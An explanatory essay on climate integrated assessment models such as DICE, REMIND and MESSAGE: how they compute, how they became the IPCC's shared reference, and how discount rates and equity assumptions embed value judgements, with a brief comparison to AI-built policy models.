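# Lessons from climate integrated assessment models for AI models that guide collective decisions

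## What integrated assessment models compute

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links economic activity, energy and land use, emissions and climate to compare possible policies. The economist William Nordhaus pioneered the approach in the 1970s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has used IAM results in its reports for more than thirty years. According to Gong, Minooei Fard and Tahri (2025) in *Improving accuracy, complexity and policy relevance*, IAMs have also informed the European Union's emissions target for 2040, China's goal of net-zero emissions by 2060 and central banks' climate stress tests.

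An IAM can give a government estimates of how fast emissions should fall, what carbon price would make them fall that fast, and how much income the effort would cost. The meaning of these numbers depends on the type of model. A cost-benefit IAM is a small model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the money value of climate damage, and its results include a recommended level of warming. A process-based IAM is large, represents technologies and land in detail, and usually starts from a warming limit that its users have already chosen. It calculates the cheapest way to stay within that limit, but not whether the limit is worth its cost.

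### One pass through a cost-benefit model

The best-known cost-benefit IAM is Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which dates from around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023, and the working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives its coefficients. The model treats the world as one economy that makes one good, and advances in five-year steps from 2020. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) reduces models of this type to three blocks: an economy that emits greenhouse gases, a climate that warms in response, and a damage block that converts the warming into lost income for the economy.

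1. Output. Capital K and labour L, together with a productivity factor A, produce gross output: Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7. Population and productivity follow paths that the modellers fix beforehand.
2. Emissions. Each unit of output releases σ tonnes of carbon dioxide, and land use adds some more. Policy removes a fraction μ of the total, the control rate: E = (σY + land emissions) × (1 − μ). Barrage and Nordhaus put μ at about 5% under current policy.
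3. Concentration. The emissions enter four notional reservoirs that empty at different speeds, and the sum of the four is the extra carbon in the air. The emptying slows as past emissions mount up, because oceans and land absorb a smaller share.
4. Temperature. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.93 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. That heating warms the surface with a delay, and in the long run a doubling brings 3.0°C.
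5. Damage. Warming of T degrees destroys a share Ω of output, where Ω = 0.003467 × T². At 3°C the loss is 3.1%.
6. Reduced output. Cutting emissions also costs a share of output, Λ, which rises steeply with the control rate: Λ = θ × μ^2.6. What remains is (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y. People consume part of it and invest the rest, and the investment becomes capital for the next five years.

The coefficient θ is the cost of eliminating all emissions as a share of world output, which falls from about 11% in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. The exponent of 2.6 makes each additional cut more expensive than the last. Halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, a sixth of the cost of eliminating them.

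So far the loop only traces consequences. To get a recommendation, a solver searches for the paths of consumption and the control rate that maximize total welfare. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, identifies these as the two variables chosen in every period. Welfare is the sum, over all periods, of population times the utility of consumption per person, discounted so that later periods count less. An extra dollar adds less utility to a rich generation than to a poor one. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) explains that on the best path, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions equals the damage that tonne would do. The money value of that damage is the social cost of carbon.

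Barrage and Nordhaus compare several runs of the model, three of which show how it behaves.

| Run of DICE-2023 | Warming in 2100 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain in present value of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 3.6°C | 10% | 4.4% | – |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6°C | 39% | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Warming held below 2°C | at most 2°C | 55% | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

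The last column shows a far larger difference between action and inaction than between one ambitious target and another, which is a reason to treat the 2.6°C optimum with caution. The optimum beats the 2°C run by about $12 trillion, roughly 0.2% of total discounted consumption, whereas either run beats current policies by around nine times as much or more. The ranking of the two targets is also fragile. In Barrage and Nordhaus's tests, the 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate falls to 2%, or if a damage estimate about three times as large replaces the standard one. All the policy runs also assume that every country takes part with one harmonised carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call "highly optimistic". They report no realistic solution for 1.5°C, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years.

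### When the target is given

Process-based models simulate the energy system, whereas DICE has a single equation for the cost of cutting emissions. Four that recur in the climate literature are IMAGE from the Netherlands, MESSAGE from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, REMIND from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, and GCAM from the United States. Gong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Potsdam and Austrian institutes, describe the energy system as a chain in which coal, wind or oil becomes electricity or fuel, which then goes to users for heating, steelmaking or travel. Each link has competing technologies with their own costs, capacities and emissions. A land-use model often runs alongside, because crops for fuel compete with crops for food.

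In simplified form, REMIND and MESSAGE minimise the discounted cost of the whole system up to the end of the century, provided that supply meets demand everywhere, new capacity adds to what already exists, and total emissions stay within a fixed amount. In practice, many modelling teams reach the emissions limit by trial. They start with a path of carbon prices, which makes fossil fuels more expensive and shifts investment towards cleaner equipment. That investment lowers the cost of the equipment through a learning curve, while higher energy prices reduce demand. If emissions still exceed the limit, the program adjusts the price path and solves again. The final carbon price is the cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions, and it need not match any tax that a government plans to levy.

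Such a solver treats all decades at once, so its investments in 2030 can take exact account of prices in 2060. Modellers call this perfect foresight. *Scenarios and Modelling Methods* (Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues, 2022), an annex to the IPCC's report on mitigation, distinguishes models with perfect foresight from those that proceed period by period with no information about later periods. It also distinguishes optimisation from simulation, which traces how a system behaves under chosen settings. GCAM and IMAGE work period by period. "Cheapest route" therefore describes what integrated assessment models usually produce, but only loosely describes how they calculate it.

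The solver can also choose only from the technologies on its list, so the model cannot identify any others as worth supporting. Gong and colleagues point out that mainstream scenarios often leave out early-stage options such as sodium batteries and thermal energy storage because modellers judge them too immature. They consider this caution understandable but still subjective.

This family of models gives governments a table of what each temperature goal requires. *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022), the IPCC chapter that assessed these results, reports that pathways keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot bring carbon dioxide emissions to net zero in the 2050s. In these pathways, the carbon price is about $220 a tonne in 2030 and $630 in 2050, and world output in 2050 is 2.6% to 4.2% lower than in a reference scenario.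 For 2°C, the loss is 1.3% to 2.7%. These losses are not the net cost of climate policy, because they omit the benefit of avoided climate damage. The vast majority of process-based pathways have no link from warming back to the economy, so they leave out steps 5 and 6 of the DICE loop, except for the cost of cutting emissions.

The distinction between the families depends partly on how the models are used, because DICE can also find the least-cost way to meet a fixed temperature target. For 2°C, it gives a carbon price of $200 a tonne in 2050, close to the $210 that Riahi and colleagues report for the process-based models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrage and Nordhaus derived DICE's cost of reaching zero emissions from a comparison of detailed process models. The IPCC's work on mitigation relies almost entirely on the target-driven use. Of the 1,686 scenarios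 that passed the quality checks for the chapter, Riahi and colleagues classified only two as cost-benefit analyses.

### Carbon budgets and overshoot

Energy models express a temperature limit in tonnes by using a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping warming within that limit. This works because peak warming depends mainly on the net carbon dioxide that accumulates until emissions reach net zero, with a further contribution from methane and other gases. In the pathways that Riahi and colleagues assessed, cumulative net emissions from 2020 until net zero were 510 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 890 billion for 2°C, with wide ranges around both. IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects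 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, a third of that budget.

Overshoot means that warming passes the limit for a time and later returns below it. Returning requires negative emissions, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. If modellers apply the limit only in 2100, the solution can exceed it in mid-century and rely on carbon removal later. Applying the limit in every year rules this out. The IPCC chapter classes an overshoot of 1.5°C as limited when it is up to about 0.1°C, and high when it is between 0.1°C and 0.3°C, in both cases for up to several decades. It placed 97 scenarios in the category with no or limited overshoot and 133 in the high-overshoot category. By October 2026 the UN Environment Programme was calling a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), so every remaining route to that limit involves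 overshoot.

### Scenarios, baselines and the shared matrix

Each of these model runs yields a scenario, which is a consistent numerical account of one possible future under stated assumptions. A baseline is a scenario without additional climate policy, against which modellers measure the effect of a policy. Modellers differ on whether the baseline includes existing policies. Barrage and Nordhaus use a baseline that continues the policies of 2023, with a carbon price of $6 a tonne that grows by 2.5% a year, and keep a separate run with no carbon price for reference. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use "business as usual" for a run with no mitigation. The same policy looks both more costly and more beneficial against a baseline with no mitigation than against one that continues existing policies, because the difference in emissions is larger.

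Research groups can combine their results only if they start from the same futures, so they share two sets of scenarios. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are four paths of greenhouse gas concentrations, labelled 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 for the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about society, with matching figures for population and economic growth. They describe sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality, and rapid growth on fossil fuels, and none includes climate policy.

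*Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the IPCC, describes the matrix that joins the two, with five storylines along one side and seven levels of heating along the other. To fill a cell, a modelling team runs one storyline through an IAM to get a baseline, then adds policy, usually a carbon price, until heating falls to the column's level. The label SSP1-2.6 means the sustainability storyline with enough policy to hold heating to 2.6 watts. Some cells have no scenario. The matrix lets a climate scientist, a crop researcher and an economist work separately on recognisably the same future.

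Riahi and colleagues state that scenarios "are not predictions or forecasts". A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, and modellers attach no probability to those conditions. A forecast claims that something will happen, so events can prove it wrong. For mitigation scenarios, modellers even choose the end point first and then solve for a path that leads there. The existence of 97 scenarios in which warming stays near 1.5°C is therefore no evidence that it will.

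The distinction is hardest to maintain for baselines. Barrage and Nordhaus extend existing policies indefinitely in theirs and defend this as standard practice in forecasting. Scenario experts insist that no baseline in the matrix is more likely than another, yet users regularly pick one and treat it as the expected future. The *Scenarios* chapter reports that researchers often used a single high-emission scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set, IS92a, as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole range. Scenarios can also become outdated, and Riahi and colleagues note that real trends have diverged from the SSPs since the first data appeared in 2014 and that the highest-emission cases have become less likely. Such divergence makes a conditional statement less useful to someone who must decide now, even though it does not refute the statement.

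### Value-laden assumptions and AI-built models

Some of the conditions in a scenario are estimates that better data could improve. Others are value-laden assumptions, which are modelling choices that evidence alone does not settle and that favour some interests or ethical views over others. The least-cost rule is an example. If the world must avoid a billion tonnes of emissions, the rule places the cuts wherever they are cheapest, regardless of country. Engineering data can identify those places, but no data can settle whether a country that grew rich on coal ought to cut first.

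Most process-based pathways follow the rule and "do not make any additional equity assumptions" (Riahi et al.). Under a uniform carbon price, poorer regions tend to bear higher costs. Defenders argue that where emissions are cut is separate from who pays, and that richer countries could cover the costs. This is sound economics, but few of the scenarios include such payments. Among the scenarios with immediate global action in the IPCC's collection, 70 included transfers of emission permits between regions and 435 did not.

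An AI-built model is a model of a society, economy or policy problem whose behaviour is largely learned by, or generated with, machine learning, as when language models play the members of a simulated public. Using machine learning to solve an IAM faster, a practice that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues review, does not by itself make the IAM an AI-built model, because people still write the equations. AI-built models are worth comparing with IAMs because both can give many institutions a common picture of futures that nobody can observe, such as the year 2100 or the result of a policy that no government has adopted. IAMs have been used this way for decades, in public and under criticism, so there is a record to examine. The comparison is limited because anyone can look up the damage coefficient in DICE and change it, while a learned model may not hold the equivalent assumption in any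 single place.

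## How a few models became the shared reference

IAMs became the common source of climate futures over about forty years, not through a single decision by a government or agency. Work on databases and committees contributed as much as work on economics and physics. The story begins before climate change was a political issue, with a world model that Nordhaus attacked.

### The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*

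*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was the first study to address global problems with a computer model. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried it out for the Club of Rome, a circle of industrialists, international officials and scientists who worried about the effects of economic growth. The team's model, World3, treated the world as a single region and tracked five quantities: population, capital, food production, pollution and non-renewable resources. Feedback loops linked these quantities. For example, more capital raised food production but also used up resources and added pollution. If growth continued in the same pattern, the model projected collapse within a century.

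Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, recount the two most prominent attacks on this result. Researchers at the University of Sussex, the first critics to obtain the technical documentation, published *Models of Doom*. In 1973 Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale, criticized an earlier version by Jay Forrester, whose method the MIT team used. Both objected that the input assumptions fixed the outcome. The models had no prices and no way to replace a scarce material with a plentiful one, so the people in them could not respond to shortage. Both critics also reran the calculations with different rates of technological change and found that small differences altered the results and could even prevent the collapse.

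The MIT team answered that it had left out some technology on purpose. It had sorted technologies into those in use, those that were feasible but not yet established, and those not yet feasible, and it excluded the last group because nobody could assess the side effects of technologies that had not been invented. This caution is defensible, but it confirms the critics' main point, since the collapse depended on a judgement about future invention that the model could not test. The critics' confidence that societies adapt was also a judgement, although Nordhaus could point to synthetic materials and birth control as evidence for it.

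Later in the 1970s, an Argentinian foundation, the economist Wassily Leontief and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each published a world study that kept the method but rejected the prediction of collapse. The Argentinian team wanted self-sufficient growth in poor countries and the OECD team wanted free trade, but all three studies relied on the kind of production function that DICE still uses, in which capital can substitute for labour. In the 1980s, critics of a large energy study at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the Austrian institute which developed MESSAGE, made the same complaint that the inputs determined the results.

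### Acid rain and the RAINS model

IIASA had more success with a narrower problem. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other pollutants dissolve in cloud water, often far from the country that emitted them. As a first step, European governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain agreed in 1985 to each cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did so without an integrated model. For the next agreement, negotiators had a uniform cut of 60% in mind.

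IIASA began building RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) in 1983. The model links each country's emissions and control costs to the transport of pollutants by wind and their effects on the ground. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how RAINS changed the talks. Negotiators gradually accepted the idea of a critical load, the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage. Soils on limestone neutralise acid but soils on granite do not, so if every country made equal cuts, some of the money would be spent where it does little good. RAINS could instead search for the cheapest set of cuts that would protect a chosen share of ecosystems.

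In 1992 negotiators asked IIASA for a range of scenarios. In one, sulphur would exceed the critical load in 7% of ecosystems, compared with 30% in 1990. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which 33 governments agreed in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving at several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. In 1999 negotiators used RAINS again for the Gothenburg Protocol, which covered four pollutants.

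Hordijk and Amann both led the work on RAINS, so they are describing a model they helped build. They also attribute part of the fall in European sulphur emissions to changes in the energy supply, which the protocol may not have caused. Their explanation of why governments trusted the model is still informative. They cite IIASA's funding and staff from both East and West, bilateral meetings where each country's experts could check the input data, and online access to the model for anyone, but not predictive accuracy.

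RAINS was an obvious precedent for climate modelling, some of which was done at the same institute, IIASA, which later extended RAINS to greenhouse gases. But climate negotiators never took national cuts from an IAM run the way other negotiators had from RAINS. IAMs gained their authority through the IPCC instead.

### From four scenarios to a framework

The IPCC needed emissions figures from the start, because climate modellers cannot project warming without them and cannot derive them from physics. It organised the first three sets of scenarios itself. The table follows the history in the *Scenarios* chapter.

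| Set | Developed | Size | Models used | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 4 scenarios | ASF (United States), IMAGE | Common inputs for climate models |
| IS92 | 1991–1994 | 6 scenarios | ASF | Estimates for the full range of greenhouse gases |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | 40 scenarios, 6 of them markers | AIM, ASF, IMAGE, MARIA, MESSAGE, MiniCAM | Four storylines and an open call for contributions |
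| RCPs | 2005–2010 | 4 pathways | AIM, GCAM, IMAGE, MESSAGE (one pathway each) | Selection from published work |
| SSPs | 2010–2016 | 5 storylines | Many | Social assumptions separate from heating levels |

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), written by 50 authors, arranged its storylines along two axes, economic versus environmental priorities and global versus regional development, and picked six marker scenarios to represent all 40 scenarios. SRES served as a reference for all three of the IPCC's working groups (on climate science, impacts and mitigation), whereas SA90 had supplied numbers to one group of scientists.

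Experts did evaluate these sets, but mostly against other scenarios. According to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, a 1995 review found that the carbon dioxide paths in IS92 reflected the spread in the published literature reasonably well. That made the set adequate for driving climate models, though the reviewers judged it unsuitable for other uses. The review could show that IS92 was typical of what modellers were publishing, but not whether the published range was sound. Few emissions scenarios had been published by then, and many of them ran a century ahead, so it is hard to see what stricter test was available.

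### The hand-over of 2006

Research using SRES was slow because each group had to wait for the previous one to finish. IAM teams produced the scenarios, climate modellers ran them, and only then could researchers begin to study the effects on crops, water or health. By 2003 the IPCC was asking what should replace SRES. According to IPCC (2005), participants at a workshop two years later agreed that there was a strong need for scientifically sound and widely supported scenarios. The IPCC then set up a task group on new scenarios, and 9 of its 31 members came from IAM teams.

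In April 2006, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, proposed to governments in Mauritius that the IPCC stop producing scenarios and instead act as a "catalyst" while the research community made them (IPCC, 2006). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–28 April 2006* (2006) lists scenarios among the items on which delegates acted, along with the budget and election procedures. Supporters of the new arrangement wanted to avoid a technocratic process and to keep the IPCC independent of work that it would later have to assess.

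The modellers had also lobbied for it. Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï interviewed 15 modellers and experts for *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action* (2019). One recalled that Pachauri knew the IAM teams wanted the task but doubted that they had the money and support for it. A few of them "got together overnight" and declared a new institution, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), with annual meetings and a scientific committee. The IAMC says it was created in 2007 "in response to a call" from the IPCC. Both accounts can be true if the modellers first persuaded the IPCC to make the call. The interview is one person's memory, but it fits the make-up of the task group.

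The three founders were Nebojsa Nakicenovic of IIASA, Mikiko Kainuma of Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies and John Weyant of Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Nakicenovic and Kainuma had both played key roles in SRES, so the hand-over changed who was formally responsible for the scenarios more than who made them.

The research communities also planned to work in parallel, as agreed at a 2007 expert meeting in the Netherlands and set out in the IPCC's *Towards new scenarios for analysis of emissions*. IAM teams would first pick the RCPs from runs they had already published, partly with policy in mind, as the inclusion of the lowest pathway showed. Climate modellers could then start without waiting for the social storylines, which the IAM teams would develop at the same time. As a result, climate projections and impact studies around the world would use heating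 levels taken from four IAMs.

### What kept the models in place

Studies can be combined only when they assume the same future, so a researcher who wants others to use a result has good reason to choose the scenarios other researchers already use. Each such choice gives the next researcher more reason to do the same, which favours an established set of scenarios even where a newer one might be better.

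In 2012 the IPCC's working group on mitigation invited teams to submit scenarios for the fifth assessment report. Entries had to be peer-reviewed and documented, supply a minimum list of variables in a standard spreadsheet, and come from a formal energy-economic model or an IAM. Cointe and colleagues count 1,184 scenarios in the resulting database, which IIASA hosts. Nobody could have put the output of thirty models on one graph without these rules, but they also excluded qualitative scenarios, however good. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, report a related criticism of the sixth report's database, which is that its template came from the IAMC and teams whose models produced other variables struggled to submit results.

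About 95% of the scenarios in the fifth report's collection came from model intercomparisons, in which several models run the same experiment under agreed rules. One team leader told Cointe and colleagues that taking part was "a matter of pedigree". Taking part was also a main source of income for European teams, because the European Commission paid for many of the projects. Modellers said the intercomparisons improved documentation and helped them understand each other's work. They also said the projects favoured common questions over developing each model's distinctive features, and one spoke of "group thinking".

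The modellers were also quick to take up new policy questions. Drawing on published literature, interviews and a quantitative analysis of documents, *Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) divides the years from 1970 to 2015 into five phases, in each of which IAMs had a distinct role between science and policy. Utrecht University's summary of the study, *Why are models so widely used in climate policy?*, says these roles included putting problems on the agenda, helping to formulate targets and monitoring whether governments' ambitions were sufficient. Van Beek and her colleagues attribute the success of IAMs partly to trust in numbers and growing computer power, but chiefly to the models' flexibility in taking in new disciplines and the modellers' active efforts to be relevant to policy. Co-author Detlef van Vuuren works at the Dutch agency that developed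 IMAGE, so he brings inside knowledge to the study but also has a stake in its subject.

A dispute over technology shows what such adjustment involved. In 1996 three American experts, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds, used results from DICE and another IAM to argue for delaying deep emission cuts, because cleaner technology would be cheaper later. As Cassen and Cointe explain, this conclusion came partly from the models' assumption that technology improves whatever governments do. The economist Michael Grubb objected that technology was not "manna from heaven". Costs fall as people build and use new equipment, which is a reason to start early. When governments began to ask how the world could stay below 2°C, modellers worked on including this effect, and by the mid-2000s most IAMs had it. The change made the models more realistic. It also kept them useful to governments, which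 were now asking how to meet a target rather than whether to act early.

The risk is that modellers also adopt the assumptions in the question. Cointe and colleagues cite a study of ADAM, a project with European Commission funding. In that project, modellers produced assessments that supported the European Union's goals rather than challenging them, although the work also opened new research questions. Van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the political*, use the term "political calibration" for the way modellers and the policy community adjusted to each other over the 1.5°C goal. This adjustment continues, with the IAMC's *Scientific Working Groups* now including one on national scenarios and one on scenarios for climate-related financial analysis.

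### The weight of IAM research in IPCC reports

To measure how prominent the field became, Gusheva and colleagues analysed all 33,585 references in the six IPCC reports on mitigation, and traced 2,108 factual statements in the summaries for policymakers to the chapters they cite. They identified IAM researchers among the most cited authors and the leaders of the main models, and counted every cited publication by these people as IAM research.

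By this count, IAM research made up 10.2% of the references on average, between three and eight times its share of the literature on mitigation. It carried more weight in the summaries, which governments approve and climate negotiators use. From the third report to the sixth, chapters with more than 20% IAM references made up 14.4% of the reports but 28.8% of the material cited in the summaries.

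The counts are approximate. Gusheva and colleagues count anyone who has published a single cited article with an IAM as an IAM researcher on every other paper, which they acknowledge inflates the total. The figure for the summaries is also imprecise because it is based on which chapter a statement cites, and a chapter that draws heavily on IAMs also contains other evidence. Gusheva and colleagues did not measure any other field in the same way, so it is unclear whether 10% is unusual for a field that studies the whole problem at a global scale. The precise ratios are therefore doubtful, but the general finding that a small field has a large presence seems secure.

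They also checked how much the people who built the models overlapped with the people who assessed them. In the third report, ten researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the IAM research cited, and all ten were also authors of the report. By the sixth report, the group had grown to 23, and 83% of them were authors. These researchers had unusual influence over what the reports covered, although drafts go through review, so IPCC authors do not simply select their own work.

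Overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Between the fifth and sixth reports the overlap rose from 76% to 83%, yet IAM research fell as a share of references. It exceeded 10% of references in over 60% of chapters in the fifth report, but in only 20% in the sixth. Gusheva and colleagues think this is most likely because other research on mitigation grew faster. They also suggest a political reason for the field's prominence in the summaries, though they did not test it. Governments may find a global result easier to approve because it implicates no particular country.

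### Usefulness and tested accuracy

IAMs arguably earned much of this position. Common scenarios let researchers compare thousands of separate studies, and no rival tool covered emissions, impacts and policy responses together. Gusheva and colleagues, who criticize the field's dominance, warn that knowledge may pass less easily between chapters of the IPCC's reports if IAM research declines and nothing replaces it as a link. They also cite earlier work that found no other field had brought its results together in such a systematic and policy-relevant form.

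Critics reply that the link with the IPCC itself kept alternatives small. Hector Pollitt and others, who favour a different kind of economic model, make this argument in New Economic Thinking's *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking*. They write that close ties between the IPCC and IAM groups reinforced the models' position, and that other approaches can answer some of policymakers' key questions. A tool that answers some questions better does not supply the common framework, but critics can fairly complain that a rival outside the database, the intercomparisons and the author teams had little chance to grow into one.

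Neither side of this argument depends much on whether IAM results have proved accurate. Some parts of the models have an empirical basis. For example, Nakicenovic and a colleague at IIASA studied about 300 historical cases of one energy technology replacing another, from 1860 to 1975, and their work informed later IAMs. But Cassen and Cointe report that the coefficient for automatic gains in energy efficiency, which supported the 1996 case for delay, matched historical data poorly.

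Testing of complete models developed late. Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation* (2017) that each IPCC assessment of climate science has a chapter on evaluating climate models. IAM researchers were calling for common evaluation standards in 1996 and were still discussing them two decades later. Most coordinated evaluation took place within model intercomparisons, where a typical diagnostic test compares how quickly each model cuts emissions under the same carbon price. Such a test shows how models differ, but it can't show which is right because it doesn't compare them with observations.

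How much this matters depends on how a scenario is used. A shared scenario can coordinate research even if the world it describes never comes about. But if a finance ministry uses the scenario's 2050 carbon price to estimate what its own policy will require, that price needs to be roughly correct, and researchers' long use of the scenario is no evidence that it is.

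## How discount rates and regional weights carry value judgements

A cost-benefit IAM ranks policies by total welfare, which it calculates by adding up gains and losses to people living at different times and in different places. Modellers have to decide how much each person counts. They use the discount rate to compare effects at different times, for example in 2030 and 2130, and regional welfare weights to compare effects in different places, for example the United States and Africa. Economists have argued publicly about the discount rate for decades, but few users of the models have heard of the regional weights.

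### The Ramsey rule

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. Many IAMs derive it from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wrote about it in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on consumption, measured in money.
- ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly reduction in the weight of people's welfare for no other reason than that they live later.
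- η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Only g is a forecast that events can prove wrong. The value of ρ depends on what present people owe to future ones. Economists can measure how patient people are about their own lives, but Stanton (2010) points out in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that measuring this is different from using it to weigh one generation against another. The value of η is partly a claim about psychology and partly an attitude to inequality, because it determines how much a loss to the poor matters compared with an equal loss to the rich.

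Small differences in the discount rate lead to large differences in how much future damage counts today. If climate change will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, a discount rate of 2% values that damage at $1 trillion ÷ 1.02^100, or about $138 billion today. At 5%, it is worth about $7.6 billion. A government that uses the lower rate could justify spending about 18 times as much to prevent the same harm.

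### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these values followed the *Stern Review* of 2006, Nicholas Stern's report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, whereas Nordhaus had used his models to recommend a gradual start. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, list the values behind the two positions. Stern used a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, and Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2.1% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Pure time preference (ρ) attracted most of the moral argument but accounts for only 1.4 percentage points of the gap. The other 2 points come from η.

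Stern held that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. His 0.1% annual discount rate on future welfare allows only for the chance of human extinction, and implies a risk of almost one in ten per century. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on combining this near-zero rate with a particular utility function. He said they would not hold under more conventional assumptions, by which he meant ones that fit observed market interest and savings rates.

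A serious argument for discounting at market rates is that if ordinary investments earn 5% a year, a climate project that returns 2% leaves future people with less than those investments would. But this holds only if someone makes the ordinary investment and passes the proceeds to the people climate change harms. Market rates also reflect the patience of people who are alive now and have money to lend, which excludes most of those who will suffer the damage.

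Other economists have tried to settle the matter with data or by asking colleagues. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, chose ρ and η to match evidence on interest rates and on the uncertainty of economic growth. This ties the values to observable evidence, but choosing to let markets determine them is still a judgement. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. Dennig and colleagues note that he still thought Stern's urgency could be justified because the damage was so uncertain.

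Specialists' views have since moved towards the middle. Drupp and colleagues (2015) surveyed 197 experts, whose median recommendation was 2%, and 92% of them were comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%. Philosophers who answered a similar survey also settled on about 2%. Nordhaus's 5.5% is outside this range. The similar rates do not reflect agreement on the ethics, since only a minority of the experts recommended a rate that followed the Ramsey rule. Differences within the range also have large effects. The trillion dollars of damage is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%. The National Academies found that official US estimates of the social cost of carbon differed by up to fivefold between rates of 2.5% and 5%.

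### Discounting when the target is already fixed

Process-based models usually work from a warming limit that governments have already chosen. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) shows that, even with the limit fixed, the discount rate determines how the work of cutting emissions is divided between generations.

A simple model based on a 1931 result by the economist Harold Hotelling treats a carbon budget like a stock of some mineral, because a tonne emitted now uses up as much of it as a tonne emitted in 2090. On the cheapest path, the discounted cost of avoiding one more tonne must be the same in every year, since otherwise moving a cut from one year to another would save money. The carbon price therefore has to rise at the discount rate. With a high rate, the price starts low and climbs steeply, which puts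 off much of the effort until later in the century.

Emmerling and colleagues then ran WITCH, a process-based IAM whose scenarios appear in IPCC reports, with discount rates from 1% to 8% and carbon budgets from 400 to 1,600 billion tonnes. Some runs included no way of removing carbon dioxide from the air, some included only BECCS (burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide), and some included both BECCS and machines that filter the gas from the air. The results below are for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes with both methods available.

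| Result from WITCH | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot of the carbon budget | 46% | 16% |

Overshoot here means the net amount of carbon dioxide that people must remove after net zero, as a share of the budget, rather than a rise in temperature beyond a target. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% cuts this removal by about 300 billion tonnes, roughly seven years of the world's total carbon dioxide emissions at the 2026 rate. At 5% the world reaches net zero seven years sooner than at 2%, because it emits more in the early decades and must then start removing the excess. An early net-zero date is therefore a poor measure of how much the present generation is doing.

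The runs in both columns meet the same carbon budget, so a government that has fixed only the budget has not chosen between them. In the 5% run, later generations pay for most of the removal. They also bear the risk that the removal fails and any harm from the period of overshoot, which calculations of such pathways typically omit.

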